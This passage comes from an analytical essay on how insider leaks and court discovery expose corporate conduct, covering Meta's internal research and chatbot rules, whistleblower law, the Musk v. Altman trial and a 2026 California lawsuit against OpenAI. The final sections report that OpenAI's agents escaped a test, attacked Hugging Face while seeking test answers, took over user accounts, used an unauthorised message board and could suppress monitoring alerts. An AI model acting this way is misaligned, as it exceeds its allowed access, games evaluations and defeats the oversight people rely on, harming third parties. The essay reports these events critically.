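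This was a fair correction, and readers who saw only a single slide could not have made it themselves. But the public now had some papers that a critic had selected and some that Facebook had chosen to release, and no way to tell how well either set represented the rest.

The surveys could not show whether Instagram caused the problems, because they recorded only what girls believed about its effects. Better evidence on cause became public only through discovery, in a November 2025 court filing in lawsuits that American school districts had brought against Meta (formerly Facebook). The filing described a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had buried the result, while Meta said the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, which may have influenced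 their answers.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News, the rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

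Meta confirmed that the leaked document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. So the leak led Meta to change its rules within weeks, without a lawsuit or anyone having to prove an injury.

A 200-page rulebook is harder to distort by selection than a folder of emails, since the leaker can't easily choose which rules it contains, but a journalist still chooses what to quote. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* includes the document's qualification that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document therefore shows what Meta would tolerate rather than what it wanted, though that hardly excuses the passage about children. It also doesn't show how often chatbots had flirted with children.

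Meta called the passage an error. Senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, found it inexplicable that it had ever been there. An early draft or the reviewers' comments might have shown whether somebody had proposed it deliberately. The day after the story appeared, Senator Hawley (2025) asked for records of this sort. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, he told the company to preserve all relevant records and hand over documents to Congress.

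Some of the background later came out through discovery. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had obtained in its own lawsuit against Meta. According to the state's filing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved letting minors use AI companions although safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The passage in the rulebook may still have been a mistake, but the messages concerned what senior people had decided and why, which no one could have learned from the rulebook alone.

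### What the law allows an employee to take

Under section 1833(b) of title 18, published on govinfo as *Exceptions to prohibitions*, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected violations of law to the government or a lawyer. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. People may also put a trade secret in a court filing if they file it under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that covers confidential information.

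The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, so it covers some people whom California's SB 53 leaves out. It does not excuse breaking into a system to get the material, or stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal judge refused to dismiss the claim because the court did not yet have evidence of why he took them or what he planned to do with them. The judge ordered him to return them in the meantime.

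Judges usually decide whether copying was justified by weighing the circumstances. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court listed the main considerations: how the employee got the documents, what they contained, who received them and why, what the company's privacy policy said, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

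Courts have ruled both for and against employees who copied documents. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a human resources executive in New Jersey had copied about 1,800 pages and given them to her lawyers in a discrimination case. The state's highest court restored a large jury award in her favour. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee had hurriedly copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, including some unrelated to the fraud she alleged. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, but left open whether public policy might protect an employee who took only what a claim reasonably required. An evaluator at an AI company would therefore be much safer copying one release checklist than a whole shared drive.

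### Giving papers to an official or a journalist

Whether a company can recover its documents also depends on who received them. Brown & Williamson tried to recover its papers from two members of Congress by subpoena, but the federal judge in *Maddox v. Williams*, Greene (1994), refused to enforce it. He wrote that health and safety authorities' right to documents about public dangers outweighs private claims over contracts or theft. Otherwise, he warned, a company could hide almost any misconduct by labelling the evidence stolen.

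This gave Williams only limited help. Greene expressed no opinion on whether the company could win damages. An appeals court upheld his decision on other grounds and, as McDermott points out, distanced itself from some of his views. Weiner reports that a Kentucky court had meanwhile forbidden Williams to discuss the papers even with his own lawyer. Anyone could read them online by then, but the company, Weiner adds, wanted him held in criminal contempt, which carried a six-month prison term.

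An employee who goes to a journalist has even less protection. American newspapers can generally publish truthful information of public concern that a source obtained illegally, if they took no part in obtaining it, but this does not protect the source. Section 1833(b) does not apply either, because a journalist is neither a government official nor the employee's lawyer. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors who had lost their jobs after speaking to a Seattle newspaper. It held that the securities whistleblower law they relied on protected reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the media.

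However, a regulator may never publish what it receives. An employee who wants the public to know could give the papers to a member of Congress and hope the member releases them. Representative Henry Waxman released some of the Brown & Williamson papers by reading them into the Congressional Record. Haugen used several routes. Her lawyers sent files to Congress, and redacted versions later reached a group of news organisations.

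### Model secrets and security holes

AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than tobacco companies had. A 1963 memo on nicotine could embarrass the company, but no reader could use it to hurt anyone. A developer's documents might describe how to train a powerful model, where its security is weak, or which prompts get it to help with a biological weapon. Copying them to a personal phone can be dangerous even if the employee publishes nothing, because the phone is usually easier to break into than the developer's systems.

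Redaction can deal with much of this. A release checklist that marks a weapons test as "waived" contains nothing a thief could use. An employee could black out the location of a security hole but leave the date of the warning, its severity rating and the manager's refusal to fix it. A report on a weapons test could omit the questions and answers but keep the score and the threshold the company had set.

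Employees who redact documents may misjudge what is sensitive. The size of a training run might look harmless to a safety researcher but be valuable to a competitor, and a skilled attacker may need only a hint about where a vulnerability is. Redaction also gives employees a second chance to be selective, after choosing which documents to take. Someone trustworthy, such as the employee's lawyer, should therefore keep the original so that an investigator can check what was redacted.

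Redaction fails when the dispute is about the technical details. To judge whether a test of a model's weapons capabilities was hard enough, an expert has to read the test questions. Giving the documents to a confidential recipient works better in such cases, provided the recipient has secure computers and people who can understand the test. A federal body that evaluates models is more likely to have both than a state attorney general's office.

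So the objection is strong for technical reports but weak for records of who decided what, and the public usually most needs to know about the decisions. Companies may not accept this distinction. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni even though, by his account, he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

### Selection by leakers and by lawyers

Trial lawyers are at least as selective as leakers. A plaintiff's lawyer who receives 35 million pages will show the jury the worst few hundred. David Bernick, a lawyer for the tobacco companies, complained to reporters during the Minnesota trial that the other side was taking documents out of context, according to the Minnesota Daily. Meta has made the same complaint about New Mexico.

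In court, the other side has a way to answer. If a lawyer reads out half of an email, the opposing lawyer can usually insist on the other half. If the defendant introduces further documents, the plaintiff can check them against the full set the company produced. When a company answers a leak, as Facebook did with its annotated slides, outsiders have no such set to check its answer against.

Suppose a careful AI developer has 200,000 internal messages about safety, and one in 2,000 would look damning out of context. A leaker could collect 100 alarming messages even though the company had behaved well. The number of such messages is therefore very weak evidence of how the company usually behaves. A single approved policy, like Meta's rulebook, can be stronger evidence than all 100 because it records what the company had agreed to allow rather than what one annoyed engineer wrote.

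Courts can also draw conclusions from missing documents. In Minnesota, the American Tobacco Company never fully obeyed orders to produce its research, and Ciresi and colleagues report that the judge told jurors they could assume the missing records would have hurt its case. A gap in a leaked file doesn't justify the same assumption, because the leaker may have lacked access, run out of time or left out a document that helped the company.

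A leak can nevertheless preserve records that discovery would miss, because companies that expect a lawsuit may review or destroy their files first. According to a Justice Department filing, two lawyers at BAT's British company warned in 1985 that American courts would very likely be able to obtain its research papers, and recommended a full review of them. An R.J. Reynolds scientist who had written a survey of the evidence on smoking and cancer in 1953 believed that the company's top lawyer had advised collecting and destroying the copies. An employee's copy from before such a clean-up can show that a record existed. If the company later fails to produce the original, a judge has good reason to ask what happened to it.

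## Testimony checked against court documents: the dispute over OpenAI's leadership

A lawsuit can also test what insiders have already told the public. Former OpenAI directors and executives had been giving their accounts of the company's 2023 leadership crisis for about two years when Elon Musk's lawsuit put several of them under oath and brought out their private messages. Their claims about particular events held up fairly well. But much of the confirmation comes from the same people repeating their claims under oath, and many of the written allegations against Sam Altman came from one executive.

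On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) reconstructs what followed. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire the entire staff, and more than 750 employees threatened to accept. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

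### A lawsuit about something else

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of both men.

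California's attorney general supervises charities and can allow a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied to be a relator with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with him. The attorney general turned them down in April 2025, as OpenAI informed the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore had to rely on his own grievance as a donor, which was enough to get him discovery without having to show that an OpenAI model had hurt anyone.

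The board crisis came into the case only because a magistrate judge ruled that Altman's removal was relevant. Sutskever's lawyer still objected repeatedly that detailed questions about the removal were a waste of time.

### How the board learned about ChatGPT

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She repeated this in a deposition that the jury watched on video. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that she said she found out from screenshots and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

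Toner knows first-hand how she found out, but not how everyone else did. Her podcast version was slightly too broad, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors at the time and also ran the company. Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. Her testimony usefully supports Toner's account, though Zilis had an obvious interest in helping Musk.

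An email telling the outside directors about the launch in advance would have refuted both women, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had strong reason to show it to the jury. No such email appears to have emerged, so their claim is probably true.

Altman's motive is harder to judge. Toner concluded that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". But ChatGPT used technology similar to what OpenAI already sold, the company had presented it as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Altman may therefore have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board.

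### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

On the same podcast, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This claim matters most for safety, because a board with wrong information about the safeguards can't tell whether they work.

The following year, a book by the journalist Keach Hagey gave a specific example. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

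Toner could testify first-hand to what Altman told the board. The committee's recorded decisions from that winter would show how many features it had approved. The trial mostly added evidence of what directors thought of Altman. Futurism quotes McCauley's testimony that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". This confirms that Toner was not alone in her distrust, but it can't establish the number of approvals.

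### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

The most specific safety claim to come out of the case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports.

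*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports what Murati said happened next. Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman was supposedly passing on, gave her a different version, and she sent the model through the safety board.

Murati was a good witness to this because she heard from both men directly, understood the review process, and was describing one statement about one model. She had since founded a competitor to OpenAI, but she also defended parts of Altman's record and had wanted him back in 2023.

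Murati's answer establishes that Altman's statement did not match what Kwon told her, but not that Altman knew this. He might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have told the two of them different things. Peters's article calls the statement a lie, which may well be right, but Murati could testify only to what each man had told her. The best evidence of what Altman knew would be whatever Kwon wrote to him at the time.

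McCauley also testified about a false statement of this kind, but according to a trial report on the site Sarkariforms, she connected it to a launch in India. She may have been describing a separate incident or confusing two, which would be an easy mistake to make about something she had heard from others several years earlier.

If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo did get its review, so her testimony is evidence about Altman's candour and not evidence that OpenAI released the model unreviewed. The review may not have been worth much, however. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

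After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the company announced that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety. The testimony undermines this account, which seems to separate trust from safety too sharply, because some of the statements the directors had stopped trusting were about safety reviews.

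### What Murati told the board

In March 2024, Mike Isaac of the New York Times reported that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before his removal (mikeisaac, 2024). Murati replied in a note to staff that she had never gone to the board with feedback about him but had given it to directors who asked.

The court evidence makes Murati's reply look technically defensible but misleading. Sutskever, who was himself a director, testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo to the directors had come from her. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board had been "a significant factor" in the decision, and that afterwards Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Murati may not have thought of giving screenshots to a colleague as going to the board, but staff who read her note in 2024 would have badly underestimated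 her part in the removal.

It is less clear what had worried Murati. Fortune (2025) relays journalist Karen Hao's report that Murati had told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In her deposition, however, she called her concerns "completely management related".

A document written more than a year before Altman's removal supports the second version. On 30 September 2022, Murati wrote a list of complaints, which she apparently shared with him. According to Field, she objected to "constant panic" over projects, shifting priorities, and a goal of $100 million in revenue that Altman wanted to reach by whatever route. She had no reason then to shape her complaints for a court. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.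 That is also a complaint about management, but it would matter a great deal for safety if one of the things he misreported was whether a model needed a review.

### Whether Altman lied to get Toner off the board

In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out.

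Sutskever's deposition supports part of this. Sutskever, who was also a director, said he had discussed Toner's departure from the board with Altman, though he could not remember the specifics, and had supported it himself at one point. Like Altman, he disapproved of her conduct, and said that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

None of this shows that Altman lied. Toner was not part of his private conversations with other directors, so on this point she relied on what they told her. Checking her account would require a director who remembered exactly what Altman had claimed, or a message in which he had claimed it.

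### What Sutskever had checked before writing his memo

Sutskever's 52-page memo looked like the strongest evidence the directors had. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his trial testimony that he spent about a year gathering the evidence. But in his deposition of 1 October 2025, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots after the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked for them.

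The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows where Sutskever got his information. The most revealing questions came from Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, who went through the memo with him and asked whom he had spoken to.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's view on the safety review | Murati's screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
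| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a talk with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | He did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati's material, which mentioned that Diane Yoon had attended meetings | He did not ask Yoon |
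| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | At least partly his own experience | He knew first-hand what Altman had told him |

Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Sutskever did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had wanted it to, although he had thought he knew when he wrote the memo. When she asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

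Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". His memo had suggested that the directors talk to two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and recalled no discussion of it. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

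The directors may therefore have counted one witness twice, because they heard Murati's complaints from her and then read many of them again in a memo signed by someone else. Outsiders who later heard that two of OpenAI's most senior executives had independently turned against Altman would have made the same mistake.

The memo still had some value as evidence. A screenshot of a message from Altman is good evidence of what he wrote, whoever supplied it, and Murati later confirmed the safety-board story under oath. Toner and McCauley also had grievances that did not come from the memo, including the launch of ChatGPT. The allegations about Y Combinator and Stripe were much weaker, because Sutskever's memo stated as fact what Murati had told him.

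A reader could not have told the strong allegations from the weak ones by reading the memo alone. Telling them apart took a few hours of questioning by a lawyer whose client wanted to discredit the memo.

### What the employees' letter meant

Testimony from people who signed the letter from more than 750 employees suggests that it was not simply the vote of confidence in Altman that many took it to be.

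Murati was the first to sign. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. She also said that her problems with Altman continued after he came back. Sutskever, who also signed, had been at a meeting where executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, a view he disagreed with.

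Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. These three can't speak for the other signatories, many of whom had substantial equity at stake. But their reasons show that people could sign while distrusting Altman, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that his accusers were wrong.

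### The former employees' brief

In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, asked the court to accept a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case. Lawrence Lessig represented them. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had told staff so and used this promise to recruit people who worried about the dangers of AI. They said the company would break that promise if the nonprofit gave up control.

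The twelve signatories witnessed first-hand what OpenAI's leaders told their staff. They joined at different times and worked on different teams, so their accounts are better evidence of a repeated message than one person's would be. They had no special knowledge of whether the promise was legally binding, which was a question for the court.

A brief is an argument, however, and signing it is not testimony. One signatory, Todor Markov, who was working for Anthropic by then, also submitted a sworn declaration. He wrote that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the old exit agreements, and he called Altman a person of low integrity. Markov could say first-hand what Altman had told the staff, but he was inferring what Altman actually knew, and the documents Vox published don't settle that question.

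Campbell went further than the brief by testifying at the trial. She said that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her own team had left the company instead of taking other jobs there. OpenAI's staffing records could confirm both points. She also conceded that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That was awkward for Musk's side, and it makes her seem more credible.

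OpenAI said in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed its restructuring that October. The dispute then turned to what that control meant in practice. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the nonprofit had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants.

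### How the trial ended

The three-week trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the jury rejected Musk's claims in two hours. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors found he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and that they did not rule on the merits. Field (2026) explains that two of his claims were too late and the third depended on one of them. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

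Musk said he would appeal. The Miami Herald quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and that the timing was a factual question, which makes an appeal harder.

The verdict is therefore no evidence about whether Altman misled the board, and it does not show that Toner, Murati and Sutskever were wrong. A verdict for Musk would have provided almost no evidence that they were right, because jurors could have decided that OpenAI broke its promises to a donor without deciding who was right about GPT-4 Turbo.

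The useful product of the case was the evidence it made public, including Murati's 2022 complaints, 78 text messages between her and Altman from the weekend of the crisis, and sworn accounts from at least four people who had served on the board. But after two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document". The judge remarked that the trial, like many others, came down to whom the jurors would believe. Even though discovery had given the lawyers access to the company's files, they were still largely arguing about witnesses.

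### What discovery missed

In discovery, lawyers get only the documents they ask for. Sutskever had also written a memo criticising Brockman, and Molo complained at the end of the deposition that nobody had produced it. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about the memo and never requested it. Whoever was right, Musk's team still lacked a document central to the dispute after months of discovery, although Sutskever said his lawyers had it.

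Witnesses can also decline to answer. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal what his lawyers had told him about who else held the Brockman memo, because those conversations were privileged. She also stopped him from saying how much his stake in OpenAI was worth, citing his privacy. He said that he still had a stake, that its value had increased since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Knowing the stake's value would help readers judge how far money might have influenced his testimony.

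Some evidence never reaches the public. Sutskever's side designated his deposition highly confidential from the start, and parts of it are public only because they later came out through the court. OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full findings. Zilis testified that this troubled her most about the episode, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Messages can also vanish before anyone sues. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear". The memo survived and became Exhibit 19. If nobody had kept a copy, the lawyers would have had to ask Sutskever what was in it, and he could not remember exactly how D'Angelo had requested it.

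The lawyers then choose what everyone else sees. Eddy complained that Musk's team had given Sutskever exhibits with highlighted passages while giving OpenAI's lawyers clean copies. Musk's lawyers also quoted from Brockman's private journal, which they had obtained in discovery. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking and argued that the passages read differently in context. Both sides had the journal and could correct each other's quotations, but readers who didn't go through the exhibits themselves had to choose between two sets of excerpts.

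Judges also exclude some material. Tech Brew reports that Molo tried to question Altman about a long New Yorker investigation into his honesty, and the judge stopped him. This is reasonable because a defendant can't cross-examine a magazine's anonymous sources, but it means a court record may contain less than a careful reader of the press already knows.

Finally, a deposition is itself testimony, and a witness under oath can still misremember. Zilis's answers at trial often differed slightly from those in her deposition. She recalled messages she had earlier said she couldn't, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Eddy told her sarcastically that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". Zilis may have been entirely honest, since rereading old messages brings back memories, but it can also lead a witness to mistake what she has read for what she remembers.

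### Safety as a by-product

Musk's case was about a charity's purpose and money, so it produced evidence on safety only in passing. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had broken its founding charter's requirement to put safety first, but Lopatto (2026) reports that the court limited questions on the subject, and that "issues of extinction are excluded". This limit was probably sensible, since the jury could decide whether Musk had sued in time without considering human extinction.

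Musk also owned a competitor and could have gained a great deal by hindering OpenAI, which argued that he was suing mainly to damage a rival. His motive helps to explain which questions his lawyers asked, though it doesn't make Murati's testimony or the text messages less reliable. The lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they asked Murati whether he had told her the truth about the safety review. What the safety board had tested, how long it had taken, and whether it had ever stopped a release mattered much less to their case.

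## Whether insider reports replace a lawsuit or start one

Safety, a side issue in Musk's lawsuit, is the main subject of the case California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state sued because in July OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly.

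California began investigating because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and OpenAI had announced it. The employees' warnings became public later, but they are almost the only public evidence of what executives knew before the attack, and California may need such evidence to win part of its case.

### Two models

In the substitution model, insiders tell the public enough that nobody needs discovery. OpenAI's exit agreements fit this model fairly well, since leaked documents proved what the terms were and the company dropped them within a week. In the trigger model, an insider's report is mainly a lead that gives officials grounds for a subpoena or gives a plaintiff enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Most of the evidence then comes from records the company has to produce.

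If the substitution model is right, we would expect those records to add little to what insiders have already revealed, and companies often to fix the problem without a court order. If the trigger model is right, we would expect officials to act after an insider speaks rather than before, cite what the insider said, and demand the records the insider mentioned. Neither model applies to a case that would have gone much the same way without an insider speaking.

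### From the warnings to the lawsuit

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which the two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried about both measuring the models' capabilities and keeping the models secure. According to the story, as reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security protocols.

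The reporters saw the employees' messages, so there is little reason to doubt that the two raised the concern. It is less clear whether the reporters saw the executives' replies or relied on the employees' description. Only the employees say that nothing changed, and they might not have known about every safeguard.

Other signs appeared before July. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents took over some Hugging Face users' accounts that month and looked for flaws in the site.

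The main attack came in July. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and, according to KQED, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Officials responded quickly. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced a joint demand from 15 states in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued its subpoena later that month. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and the evaluator METR published its own investigation. By 6 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

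The Times published its story about the warnings on 29 September, eight weeks after the states' letter and more than three weeks after news of California's investigation. California served a subpoena on 29 or 30 September (the state's documents seem to differ by a day). Its lawyers are very unlikely to have drafted the subpoena in response to the story, because they would have had a day at most.

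Constantin reports that the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI on 29 October cited the two warnings. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned them in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter about the incident. Lawmakers learned of this important omission because insiders talked to reporters.

The published dates are therefore evidence against the idea that insider reports started the investigations. Bonta could still have received a private tip in the spring, which might not be publicly known because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests.

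### What California claims and wants

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, names as defendants the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It makes two claims, both under laws much older than modern AI.

California claims, among other things, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to build the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling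 dangerous models.

California's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or passable roads. The state argues that badly contained agents endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's examples of what an agent might disrupt include power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

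California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Barmann says the state is seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only civil penalties and equitable relief (orders to act, to stop or to return money).

The penalties would depend heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. The penalties would total $400,000 if 80 incidents each counted once against each defendant, or $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the state counts in the Hugging Face attack were a violation. Both amounts are small for a company worth about $1 trillion, so the order to change its testing probably matters more.

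### Where the allegations come from

California pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but did not witness. Lawyers who plead this way don't have to name their sources in the complaint, but many of the allegations can be matched to information that was already public.

| Allegation | Apparent source |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement and technical report |
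| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI leaves out or removes some safeguards when testing models | OpenAI's statements |
| Agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts | A report OpenAI published in October |
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR's report |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks | OpenAI's and METR's reports |
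| Agents attacked other organisations, including a foreign government's health database | OpenAI and the press, in unclear proportions |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general |
| OpenAI withheld details of those incidents | The state's own dealings with the company |
| AI may soon escape human control irreversibly | Current and former OpenAI employees |
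| Agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | Cannot be determined |
| OpenAI broke its own policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | Cannot be determined |

OpenAI itself is the largest source. Even the missed warning signs that Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* came from the company's own technical report. To support the claim about misleading statements, California can compare OpenAI's promises with its account of what happened. The state does not have to prove that executives knew the promises were false, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids statements likely to mislead people, whatever the speaker intended.

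The most important new fact, the count of more than 80 incidents, came from the investigation. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the state's claim that only 27 were public when it sued. By that count, neither insiders nor METR had disclosed the other 53 or more, about two-thirds of the total. This is strong evidence against the substitution model.

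The number should be read with care because, as Radar Digital notes, losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that the agent successfully attacked anyone. OpenAI may also have found many of the incidents by searching its logs after July, in which case few employees could have reported them earlier.

In its opening pages, the complaint uses insiders most clearly when it quotes current and former staff who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation helps California argue that the matter is urgent, but it is a forecast about AI and doesn't prove anything about how OpenAI ran its tests.

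The allegation that OpenAI pressed on despite the evidence sounds like the Times story, which Marcus predicted would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued. But neither those opening pages nor Barmann's and Boone's accounts of the suit mention the two employees or their emails. California might have been relying on the story, on the sign that OpenAI's team saw in May, or on something it obtained privately. A newspaper article would be weak evidence at a trial because the reporters did not witness the exchange, so the state would want the emails.

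### What METR could and could not see

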